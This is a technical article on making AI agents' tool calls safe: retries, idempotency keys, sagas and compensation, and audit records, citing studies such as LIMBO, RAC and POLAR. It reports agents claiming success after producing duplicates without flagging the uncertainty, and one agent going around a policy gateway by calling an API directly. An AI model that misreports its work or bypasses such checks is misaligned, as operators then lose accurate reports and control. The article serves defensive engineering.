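The 74% rate for double deliveries mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools lack protection against repeats, rather than how well the agents behaved, so it would differ with other tools. Every frontier model had nearly the same rate. The agents received an ordinary success message and had no reason to react, so only a key sent in advance could have helped.

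### Why checking first can't be enough

Suppose the gateway checks the balance before every retry, and the payment service has no keys. The times below are invented, except for the 90-second delay, which matches LIMBO's:

```
Seconds            0       30        35            40            90
                   |-------|---------|-------------|-------------|
Gateway            sends   timeout   reads $480    sends again   no message
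Balance if lost    $480    $480      $480          $360          $360
Balance if late    $480    $480      $480          $360          $240
```

Up to the 40th second, the gateway receives the same information whether the first request is lost or late. If it retries the refund when the request is lost, it will also retry when the request is late, in which case both refunds execute.

Li turns this into a proof for any rule that depends only on what the caller can observe:

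1. Assume the rule always completes the refund when the first request is lost, at most T seconds after the timeout. Without a key, it can do so only by sending the refund again.
2. Let λ be the lag before a new refund becomes visible to someone who reads the balance.
3. Now suppose the first request isn't lost but executes δ seconds after the timeout, where δ is greater than T + λ.
4. Until the rule sends the refund again, every reading is the same as if the request were lost. The rule therefore sends it again in this case too.
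5. The first request then executes as well, and the customer gets two refunds.

Whatever value T has, the rule fails when the delay is longer. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because the information the model needs doesn't exist yet. Never retrying avoids the duplicate, but then some customers get no refund.

The proof allows one exception for a caller without keys. If the service guarantees that no request executes more than Δ seconds after the timeout, the gateway can wait Δ + λ seconds and then check whether the request executed. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

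LIMBO's agents sometimes waited before retrying, but not long enough. LIMBO's list of sent email lags by two minutes, so a message that goes out at 90 seconds appears in it at 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits two minutes will check the list at 150 seconds, find nothing, and send the message again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a delayed request produced a duplicate.

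Frontier models produced fewer duplicates with tools that gave them no way to check whether a request had gone through (13%) than with tools that did (28–31%). When they couldn't check, the agents escalated to a simulated human operator in 87% of episodes. The operator examined the services' true state and replied after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request with a 90-second delay had executed. When agents could check, they relied on the result even when it was out of date.

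### How long would the gateway have to wait?

In another experiment, Li had software around the agent do the waiting. When the agent repeated a call whose outcome was unknown, the software waited until a set time, plus any documented lag, had passed since the original request. It then checked for the effect and sent the repeat only if it found none. Li tested four models in two versions of the experiment, one in which every delayed request executed after 90 seconds and one in which delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

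| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average episode length, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | – | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

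"Exactly once" here means that everything the task required happened, nothing happened more often than required, and the agent damaged no unrelated records.

When the delay was short and known, waiting worked better than idempotency keys, which some agents used incorrectly. When delays varied, even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the test cases, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. Although the exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, the proof applies regardless, so any fixed wait is unsafe if a request can take longer.

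If a service supports conditional requests but not idempotency keys, the version check used to catch stale previews also offers some protection against duplicates. Whichever copy of the refund request executes first changes the charge's version, so the service refuses the other. This works only if the gateway retries with the original condition. If it reads the charge again and sends a new request conditional on the current version, the service can issue a second refund.

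### What keys changed in the tests

In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing and one social network accept idempotency keys. Li also ran a version in which every tool that isn't already idempotent accepts one, with a short explanation in its description. The duplicate rate, averaged over all the injected faults, fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without being told to.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, normal tools | Duplicates, keys on every write |
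|---|---|---|
| Executed, response lost | 9% | 4% |
| Executed, status 500 | 21% | 6% |
| Executed late | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped partway | 25% | 0% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

These rates combine three frontier models with one weaker model, so the first row is well above the 0.5% for frontier models alone. Li added this experiment and the waiting experiment after registering the study's hypotheses, and classifies both as exploratory.

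A second proof in the paper explains the improvement. If the service executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome to repeats, a caller can retry with the same key until it gets an answer. The original request, the retry and any duplicate created by the network all carry the same key, so only one of them has an effect. The service must also keep the key long enough to cover the retries and eventually return a usable answer rather than a stored 500 error.

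The remaining duplicates occurred because agents used keys inconsistently. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of them caused duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

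With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of harness made little difference. All four harnesses produced duplicates in 35–37% of episodes where the request had executed or arrived twice, and in no episodes once every write accepted a key. When the client software silently repeated failed calls without keys, as many libraries do by default, exactly-once success with the normal tools fell from 72% to 50%. The agent could not check first, because the repeat had already happened by the time it got an answer.

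Stripe's libraries can generate a key and retry with it, which makes those retries safe. But if an agent sees an error and calls the refund tool again, the library treats this as a new operation and may generate a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers to create and store the key themselves if their application retries across separate library calls or after a restart.

### Can the key be computed from the call?

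One way to get the same key for every attempt is to calculate it from the call. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, do this in a wrapper around an agent's tools:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The hash is a digest, like the one that ties an approval to its call. The time bucket is an interval, such as ten minutes, so the same call has a new key later in the day. If the outcome is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the action took effect. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only on "false".

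The researchers compared the wrapper with an agent that retried immediately, using Gemini Flash-Lite and two simulated tasks. They tested each task at three fault levels, with 25 runs per method at each level. In a task to send a customer one welcome message, duplicates occurred in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs across the three levels with immediate retries, and in 0%, 16% and 20% with the wrapper. In an invoicing task, the rates fell from 32%, 52% and 76% to 0%, 16% and 20%.

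The comparison favours the wrapper, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of the keys. In a separate run, an agent that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of cases, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the baseline. Checking seems to have provided most of the benefit. It isn't clear why duplicates remained, since a service that honours the keys should have caught any repeated call with the same key.

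The formula has its own problem, which appears when the wrapper recalculates the key. The wrapper reuses one key for its own retries, but it has to recalculate the key if it reports a failure and the agent repeats the call, or if it restarts and has lost the key.

Suppose the buckets are ten minutes long and begin on the hour. The gateway sends the $120 refund at 11:59:40, and the request times out at 12:00:10. The gateway retries immediately, but the retry falls into a new bucket and gets a new key. If the payment service has already executed the first request, it pays another $120. If the first attempt comes at a random moment and the retry follows d seconds later, the chance that the retry falls into a new bucket is d/B, where B is the bucket length in seconds and d is smaller than B. Here it is 30/600, or 5%.

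A one-hour bucket reduces this to 0.8%, but longer buckets make the service more likely to mistake a new request for a repeat. Suppose two $40 glasses from the order arrive broken. The customer reports one, the agent refunds $40, and five minutes later the customer finds the other. The second refund has the same agent, action and payload, and probably falls into the same bucket, so the service treats it as a repeat and returns the stored response. The agent then tells the customer that both refunds went through, although the shop has paid only $40.

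| Situation | Key the refund needs | Key from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Retry within the bucket | The same | The same |
| Retry in the next bucket | The same | A new one, so the shop may pay twice |
| Retry with a reworded reason | The same | A new one, so the shop may pay twice |
| Two intended $40 refunds within a bucket | Two different ones | The same, so the shop pays once |

The third row arises if the refund tool has a free-text field for the reason. A model may write "glass broken" on the first attempt and "arrived with a broken glass" on the second, which changes the payload. The shop could leave that field out of the hash, but no choice of fields or bucket length can distinguish a retry from a deliberate, identical second refund, because the call doesn't contain the intent behind it.

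### One key for each intended refund

The gateway needs a record of the intended action that exists apart from the call. In the shop, this could be a damage claim. The customer reports each broken item through the shop's own form, the shop's system gives each report a claim number, and the gateway allows one refund per claim. The refund tool then takes the claim number as an argument, and the gateway assigns the key:

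```python
def key_for(call):
    # Finding and creating the record must happen in a single step
    action = store.find_or_create(
        claim_id=call.claim_id,
        arguments=call.arguments,
        new_key=random_uuid(),
    )
    if action.arguments != call.arguments:
        raise NeedsReview("The arguments changed after the first attempt")
    return action.key
```

The two glasses have different claim numbers and therefore different keys, so the shop pays $80. A retry of either refund gets that refund's original key, no matter when it happens. Two agents working on the same claim also get the same key, which they wouldn't if the formula included the agent's identity. The `arguments` should contain only the fields that affect the payment, so that a reworded reason doesn't count as a change.

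Stripe suggests a similar approach for purchases, deriving the key from the shopping cart's ID. The model could supply the wrong claim number, just as it could supply the wrong charge ID, so the gateway has to check that the claim belongs to the customer and the charge. When a refund goes to a clerk for review, the gateway should create the record beforehand and use that record's key after the clerk approves. If the clerk changes the amount to $90 before the gateway has sent anything, the edited refund can safely have a new key.

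Some actions have no claim number. For an ordinary email, the gateway can treat an identical call as a retry while the outcome of the first is unknown. After a confirmed success, an identical call could be a deliberate second message or a confused repeat. The gateway can ask the agent which it is, or escalate if a mistake would be serious. For refunds, assuming a retry is safer while the outcome is uncertain, since a customer will complain about a missing $40 but perhaps not about an extra $40.

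The gateway should also replace any key that the model supplies. LIMBO's agents occasionally changed their keys between attempts. Models also tend to write readable keys. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 built its key from the product's name, the version and the social network. Jena and colleagues warn that attackers may use easily guessed keys to retrieve other clients' stored responses. They recommend random identifiers and advise services to combine the key with something specific to the client.

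The gateway's messages also need careful wording. Li tested a layer that added keys where tools accepted them, checked before retries, and told the model that it would do so. With LIMBO's normal tools, this message reduced GPT-6 Sol's escalations after a delayed request from 12% of episodes to 3% and raised its duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. Telling the model that the refund's outcome is unknown would be more accurate than promising to check.

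### Agents that report success after a duplicate

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed nothing in the final report's field for uncertain operations.

Most of these reports were probably mistakes rather than attempts to hide something. Li's rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from requests that executed late or that the network delivered twice. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing an announcement on LinkedIn. It checked the recent posts, published the announcement again, and checked once more before moving on. The original request executed 90 seconds after it was sent, so the announcement appeared twice. The agent could still have reported that the timeout left some doubt, but agents had no sign of a problem when the network delivered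 a request twice.

The gateway records every timeout, so it can flag uncertain outcomes whatever the agent reports. If it is unclear whether the $120 refund went through, the gateway can mark it as unconfirmed on the clerk's screen until it finds the refund in the payment service's records. It can't detect double deliveries this way, because they produce no error. To find those, the shop has to compare the refunds the payment service made with the claims it meant to pay, and look for any claim with two refunds.

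## What can be undone after a call?

Suppose the shop compares its payments with its claims and finds one claim with two $120 refunds. It can only ask the customer for $120 back. If the customer pays, the balance is right again, but both refunds and the new payment stay in the records.

If a call damages a file on the agent's own computer, and the computer keeps snapshots, restoring one brings back the file as it was before the call. This is a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. A payment is harder to undo. Asking for the money back is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

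### From transactions to sagas

Databases have long offered rollback through transactions, which group several operations so that they take effect together or not at all. A program begins a transaction, makes its changes and commits them. If anything fails before the commit, the database discards all the changes, and other users normally never see the unfinished state.

To provide this, a database often locks the records involved, so other programs have to wait. A wait of a few milliseconds is acceptable, but an hour's wait while an agent works on an order is not. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that long or highly concurrent transactions can severely slow a system or cause one rollback to trigger others. Special protocols can extend a transaction over several systems, but *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that they add coordination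 work and can leave participants blocked. The shop's payment company and mail provider are also unlikely to take part in such a transaction.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative for long-running work. A saga is a sequence of small transactions, T1 to Tn, that commit one at a time. Each has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. If step j fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

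```
No failure:         T1, T2, ..., Tn
Failure at step j:  T1, ..., T(j-1), C(j-1), ..., C1
```

A failed step needs no compensation if it changed nothing. A timeout doesn't prove that nothing changed, so the system must first check whether the step took effect.

Suppose a customer orders a $60 lamp, and the shop's agent reserves the stock, charges the card and sends a confirmation. The mail provider rejects the message:

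| Event | Lamps available | Card statement | Mail to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 10 | Empty | None |
| T1: reserve a lamp | 9 | Empty | None |
| T2: charge the card | 9 | $60 charge | None |
| T3: send the confirmation (fails) | 9 | $60 charge | None |
| C2: refund the card | 9 | $60 charge, $60 refund | None |
| C1: release the lamp | 10 | $60 charge, $60 refund | None |

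The stock is back at ten, and the customer has the $60 back. But the customer's statement may still show both the charge and the refund, and the payment company may keep its fee. Other customers could see the reservation while it lasted. If this had been the last lamp, someone might have found it sold out and bought one elsewhere. A single database transaction would have hidden the reservation until the order was complete.

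Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because, if the shop released the lamp first, another customer could buy it before the first had been refunded, and the refund might then fail. The timing of the confirmation mail matters too, because the shop can't recall it. If the agent sent it first and the card then failed, the shop would have to send a correction.

A saga also needs a rule for which failures justify undoing earlier steps. If a confirmation email is rejected, most shops would rather retry it, or show the confirmation on the customer's account page, than cancel a paid order.

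### How far an action can be undone

Actions fall into four classes:

| Class | What the operator can get back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The earlier state itself | An edit to a file that is in a snapshot |
| Compensable | An equivalent state, through a new action | A stock reservation that the shop can release |
| Partly compensable | Some of what was lost | A flight booking with a cancellation fee |
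| Neither | Nothing | A password emailed to a stranger |

How reversible a call is depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A deleted file can be restored if a copy exists, and a booking may be free to cancel until Friday but expensive to cancel afterwards. A policy engine that sorts tools into fixed classes of reversibility will therefore misclassify some calls unless it also looks up the relevant deadline or backup.

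The refund tool is a good compensation for a charge, because the shop can pay the customer without asking. But the shop needs the customer's consent to charge the card again, so a mistaken refund is compensable if the customer agrees, partly compensable if the customer returns some of the money, and otherwise not compensable. Since the gateway can't determine the outcome in advance, it should treat a refund as irreversible when deciding whether to allow it.

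The chance of recovery still affects how much a review is worth. If two in three customers would return a mistaken $120 refund, the average loss per mistake falls to $40. As in the earlier example, assume that 2% of refunds are mistakes and a reviewer catches half of them. Each review then saves an average of $0.40 instead of $1.20, so it no longer covers its assumed cost of $1.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, recommends identifying a change's irreversible side effects before enabling it and controlling those effects more strictly. The same advice applies to an organization adding a tool.

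### Holding an effect back

An operator can often make an action easier to undo by delaying the part that can't be reversed.

With delayed sending, the gateway holds an email in a queue for, say, ten minutes. Deleting it from the queue during that time undoes the call completely. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the message before it goes out. The gateway also has to tell the agent that the email is queued, or the agent may fail to find it among the sent messages and send another. The shop could hold approved refunds for an hour in the same way, since few customers would notice, but a warning about a stolen card should go out at once.

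Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, while a separate job erases it after perhaps 30 days. Removing the mark restores the record. The agent should have permission to set the mark but not to run the erasing job. Soft deletion isn't enough when a customer has asked the shop to erase personal data, because the data is still there.

Backups protect against changes that nobody noticed in time. They should be stored where neither the agent's credentials nor any command that deletes the original can reach them, as Railway's off-site copies were in the PocketOS case. Restoring a backup also discards changes made since it was taken. If the shop restores last night's database at five in the afternoon, it loses the day's orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere.

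### Who supplies the inverse action?

Compensating for a call requires another call that offsets it, with the right arguments. A developer can specify both in advance, or a language model can infer them.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for running agents' actions that lets the user see the result of an action and then keep it or undo it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code beforehand. To undo a web API call, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, a model writes the reverse call and GoEX records whether it worked, which is meant to limit the model to one mistake. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table and limit the agent to the calls in it.

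Pairing a call with its reverse requires care even when the pair seems obvious, because the two may take different arguments. For example, deleting a Slack message seems to reverse sending one, but the delete call might also take the number of messages to delete.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo for databases. In the first, a model writes a reverse operation, which GoEX tests in a container on a small database that the model also makes up. The model could make the same mistake about the real database in both the operation and the test. In the second, GoEX leaves a transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, which guarantees the undo but slows down other users. GoEX handles files in a similar way, using Git for the guaranteed undo. Before deleting an email, it could keep a local copy.

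When a call can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can do. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX implements this crudely, by searching the user's prompt for service names and supplying credentials only for those services. The paper reports no measurements of either undo or confinement.

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of cooperating agents. It records each operation's inputs, outputs and inverse, and keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that depend on the flight, and cancels them. According to Perera and colleagues, a model chooses the compensating calls, finds their inputs and generates the code that carries out the plan, so an error by the model can affect both the original work and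 the rollback.

STRATUS is a system of agents that repair faults in cloud software. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it divides a repair into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of actions and can reverse them. Whether a transaction commits depends on a numerical measure of how severe the system's problems are. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists this kind of rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

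### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera and colleagues, from the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, wanted recovery to depend less on the model. Their system, RAC, runs alongside an existing agent:

1. It records every tool call, with its inputs and result, in a log.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC retries it. If that doesn't help, a model looks for an alternative tool.
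3. If no alternative works, RAC goes back through the log and runs a compensation for each completed call, latest first.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so the agent can continue from what actually happened.

RAC looks for compensations first in the developer's configuration and then in the tool's MCP definition. If neither has one, it asks a model. The researchers propose a new MCP annotation for this purpose, which is not part of the standard. For the card charge, it could look like this:

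```json
{
  "name": "charge_card",
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "issue_refund"
  }
}
```

`issue_refund` should not have the same kind of annotation pointing back to `charge_card`, because RAC would then charge the customer without asking. Leaving the annotation out isn't safe either, since a model might suggest the same pair. If the model finds no compensation, RAC assumes the tool has no side effects and could complete a rollback with the $120 refund still paid out. This rule is meant to avoid raising errors for harmless tools that have no inverse, such as one that prints text. A shop would also need a way to mark a tool as having effects that only a person can deal with.

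The researchers compared RAC with an ordinary agent built in LangGraph (a popular framework), the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM. They couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to work and had to repair it, so its results come from a modified version. They ran each task three times, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the successes on three tasks they added, in which the prompt doesn't mention the failure:

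| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM, modified | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the only good test of compensation, because it is the only one that clearly required a rollback. In the scheduling tasks, RAC needed to retry or give up cleanly, and it compensated for nothing. In the flight task, the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC made about 15 compensations there, when two would have been enough, so the agent probably booked and cancelled repeatedly. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and the other systems failed all three runs of this task. Overall, RAC succeeded in two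 of its six attempts at the flight task.

On τ²-bench's existing customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had almost the same success rates, between 97% and 100%. But the benchmark also counts handing a request to a person as a success. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of the requests and SagaLLM 2%. RAC used more tokens, 176,000 per task compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

SagaLLM's main problem was repeated planning. On the task with temporary failures, it took 532 seconds, while RAC took 18. On the task with permanent failures, with the limits removed, SagaLLM made ten new plans, carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. In a real shop, each compensation could be a cancelled order or a refund that a customer sees.

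### Discarding work before it counts

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) avoids inverse actions for work that can stay private to the agent. Its data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. Ordinary code adds a cycle's results to the workspace and the agent's memory only after validation succeeds. Otherwise it discards them and the agent tries again.

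Validation includes a check for execution errors and a model's review of the work. A small second model also measures how much more probable the generated code becomes when that model is given the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5 as its main model, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With GLM-5.2 the gap was smaller, 77.4% against 74.2%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. When the researchers left failed steps in the workspace and memory in one of the benchmark's six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3%, evidently because those steps misled the agent later on.

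These tests cover files and calculations. Sun and colleagues also want agents' skills to compensate automatically for external effects, but they didn't measure that. A refund sent during a failed cycle would remain even after a wrong analysis was removed from the workspace.

### Working out the way back first

The developers of POLAR reversed the usual order. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a way to undo the change and refuses the call if it can't find a good enough one. People write the inverse relations by hand for each set of tools. Every relation has a weight w, between 0 and 1, for the author's confidence in it:

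| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action is reversible while a condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR assembles a recovery path from these relations and the current contents of the database. The path's score is that of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. For a booking with a cancellation fee, a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 would give a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so POLAR would block the booking. POLAR never executes the recovery path, so it doesn't test whether the path works.

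Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on three τ²-bench domains with six agent models. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 model-domain combinations. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail results were worse. With gpt-oss-120B, the reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked this model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times because returns have external effects, although customers often have good reasons to return things. The shop's refund tool would also get a score of 0, so this version of POLAR would block every refund, even a justified one for $20.

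It is also unclear whether the recovery path contributed anything to the airline gains. A version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses blocked nearly every change, because no airline tool has one. Its gain of 0.087 was still about the same as full POLAR's 0.080 in that experiment. This fits the results for NOMOS, the rule compiler, which suggested that many of these airline tasks end correctly when the agent changes nothing.

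A recovery path would probably be more useful for deciding which calls need a person's approval. POLAR has an option to require approval, but it looks for words of consent in the user's recent messages, and in the shop the user is the customer who wants the money. The paper gives no reliable results for that option.

### How common is rollback, and does it work?

Few research systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on agents that keep information between sessions. Of the 435 publications it classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 exposed a rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover three different abilities: restoring the agent's internal state, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and undoing external effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues consider the last even rarer. Because the survey is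 about agents' stored state, its count is weak evidence of how often commercial products include an undo button.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence on 38 coding harnesses and other agent runtimes in use, along with 12 research systems. Among the 38, undo for the agent's own changes was common, but none offered compensation for the external effects of an agent's actions. The two that came closest only cleaned up records that the framework itself had written.

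The study found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. Recovery was complete in 19, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in ten. Only one of the 15 reports about rollback described a full recovery. These figures aren't failure rates, because people mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, and 98 of the 128 rested entirely on GitHub issues. Language models also did the initial classification, which Hapuarachchi, a co-author of the RAC paper, then checked. The individual cases are still useful because they show how an undo can work as designed and cause a new loss.

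### When other changes get in the way

An agent's undo command can revert too much or too little. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its undo command after a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that reverting a task undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents (agents that the main one had started).

The same problem arises when two agents change one number. Suppose the shop has ten lamps, and agent A takes a snapshot before reserving one:

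| Event | Lamps available |
|---|---|
| A takes a snapshot | 10 |
| A reserves one lamp | 9 |
| B sells two lamps | 7 |
| A restores its snapshot | 10, although the correct number is 8 |
| Or A releases its lamp instead | 8 |

Restoring the snapshot erases B's sale from the stock count. Compensation is better here because adding one lamp gives the right result whatever B did in between.

Some changes have no simple inverse once another change has followed them. Suppose A lowers a price from $50 to $40, and B then raises it by 10% to $44. Setting the price back to $50 discards B's increase. Adding $10 gives $54, but without A's change the price would have been $55. To catch such conflicts, the gateway can store the record's version number after A's change and undo the change only if the version is still the same. If it isn't, a person should decide what to do.

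Undoing a change is even harder if somebody has already acted on it. Suppose an agent accepts a damage claim, and another agent orders a replacement lamp from a supplier because of it. Reversing the claim doesn't cancel the order. SagaLLM's dependency graph addresses this for the operations it records, but the shop's logs don't show what the customer did after receiving $120, such as buying a lamp elsewhere. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents' memories, where a corrected fact can coexist with old summaries based on the wrong version.

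### When the compensation fails

A compensation is itself a call, so it can time out, run twice or lack permission. Each compensation therefore needs its own idempotency key, separate from the key of the action it offsets.

RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and returns an error for the user, at least in the published pseudocode. In the lamp order, a failed refund would therefore leave the lamp reserved. Stopping is reasonable if the remaining compensations depend on the failed one, and here it prevents the shop from selling a lamp that somebody has paid for. If they are independent, the system should carry on. For example, if it is cancelling hotel bookings in two different cities and one hotel's website is broken, it should still cancel the other booking.

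Some compensations will never succeed, for instance when a card account has closed. The gateway should stop retrying after a set time and give a person a list of the completed steps, the successful compensations and the remaining effects. In Hapuarachchi's data, stored logs had the best results of any recovery mechanism. Seven of the 25 reports about them described a full recovery and none described an outright failure, because people could use the logs to find the damage and repair it themselves.

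## What should be recorded when a call is blocked?

The support agent proposes a $500 refund on the $480 charge, and the gateway refuses it. A week later the customer insists that the agent promised the money, and the shop's accountant wants to know whether any of it went out. To answer them, the shop needs stored evidence for three separate claims:

1. The agent proposed this call.
2. A particular rule, in a particular version of the policy, stopped it.
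3. Nothing took effect.

A log entry with the verdict "deny" supports the first two claims, as long as the gateway recorded them correctly. It is poor evidence for the third, because a gateway with a bug could forward the call even after the policy engine logs a denial. The agent could also have sent the refund without going through the gateway, just as the PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly. Or the blocked call may be a retry of an earlier one that went through.

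Evidence for the third claim has to come from the system that would have acted. For the refund, the gateway can query the payment service for all refunds on charge ch_1042. If the list is up to date and empty, no refund had executed by the time of the query. The remaining balance alone is less useful because another agent may have refunded $50 in the meantime, and only the list shows which refund changed it.

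The lack of a server entry in a trace is weak evidence too. If the client and server share a trace ID, as they do with the Go library in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), and the trace of a denied call has no entry from the server, the call probably never arrived. But many operators keep only a sample of their traces, and a request sent by another route wouldn't carry the trace ID.

The shop can check that denied refunds did not go through by comparing the day's refunds under the gateway's credential with the calls the gateway allowed. A refund without a matching allowed call means that something bypassed the policy. This comparison covers all of the day's denials for that credential, so the gateway needs to query the payment service about individual denials only for large or irreversible actions.

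### The record of the $500 refund

This is the complete record, with the identifiers invented:

```json
{
  "record_id": "rec_2051",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:22.418Z",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "user": "customer_311",
  "task": "conversation_8812",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "charge_id": "ch_1042",
    "amount_cents": 50000,
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "facts": {
    "source": "billing system",
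    "read_at": "2026-10-07T14:03:22.391Z",
    "captured_cents": 48000,
    "refunded_cents": 0,
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "policy": {
    "path": "shop/refunds/decision",
    "version": "refunds-41",
    "rule": "over_balance",
    "decision_id": "4f0c9a52-7d3e-4b61-8a15-c2e6d90b7f34"
  },
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "Refund exceeds the unrefunded balance",
  "preview": null,
  "approver": null,
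  "retry_of": null,
  "effect": {
    "forwarded": false,
    "status": "none_found",
    "source": "payment service",
    "checked_at": "2026-10-07T14:03:23.102Z",
    "refunds_on_charge": []
  }
}
```

The contents of `effect` become available later than the rest of the record. In an append-only log, the gateway would write them as a second entry with the same `record_id`, and the reader would see the two entries joined as above. Until the second entry exists, the status should be "not_checked".

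The record has separate fields for the agent and the user because one agent serves many customers. The task field links the denial to the conversation, where the shop can check what the agent told the customer.

The arguments to record are the parsed values that the policy engine evaluated. If the gateway refused a call because it couldn't parse it, there are no parsed values, so the gateway should keep the raw text. These calls are easy to leave out of the record. Jin and colleagues say the trace in their harness, Agentao, should contain a permission decision for every attempted call, but in their pseudocode an invalid proposal only produces an error message for the model, and the loop continues without recording a decision.

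If the arguments are sensitive, the gateway can store a hash of them instead. An ordinary hash offers little protection for short values. A $480 charge has only 48,000 possible refunds in whole cents, so anyone who knows the charge ID could hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which needs a secret key to compute, prevents this. However, a reviewer can then confirm a suspected amount but can't read it from the record.

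Recording the facts lets a reviewer check whether the denial was right at the time. If the customer pays for another item on the same charge next week, a $500 refund could fit within the new balance, and without the original facts the denial would look like a mistake. The policy version matters for the same reason, since an edit may change the conditions of `over_balance`. It is better to count denials by the rule's name than by the reason, because somebody may reword the reason.

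The gateway refused this call outright, without running a preview or requesting approval. Writing `null` in the `preview` and `approver` fields distinguishes a step that didn't happen from one the software failed to record. For an escalated call, `preview` would hold the predicted effect, and `approver` would hold the reviewer's identity, their answer and when they gave it.

If the agent then proposes $480, the new record's `retry_of` field contains `rec_2051`. The new record links to the old one so that the gateway never has to edit an old record. The gateway can recognise the retry by its task, tool and charge.

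### What OPA's decision log contains

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can supply much of this record. According to its *Decision Logs* documentation, OPA can print each decision to the console or send decisions to a server in batches. It also returns a `decision_id` to the gateway, which can copy the ID into its own record.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and measurements from software, records each operation as a span with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span named `execute_tool`, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the agent span that surrounds it.

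| Information | OPA decision log | OpenTelemetry spans |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and task | In `input`, if the gateway sends them | Agent and conversation IDs |
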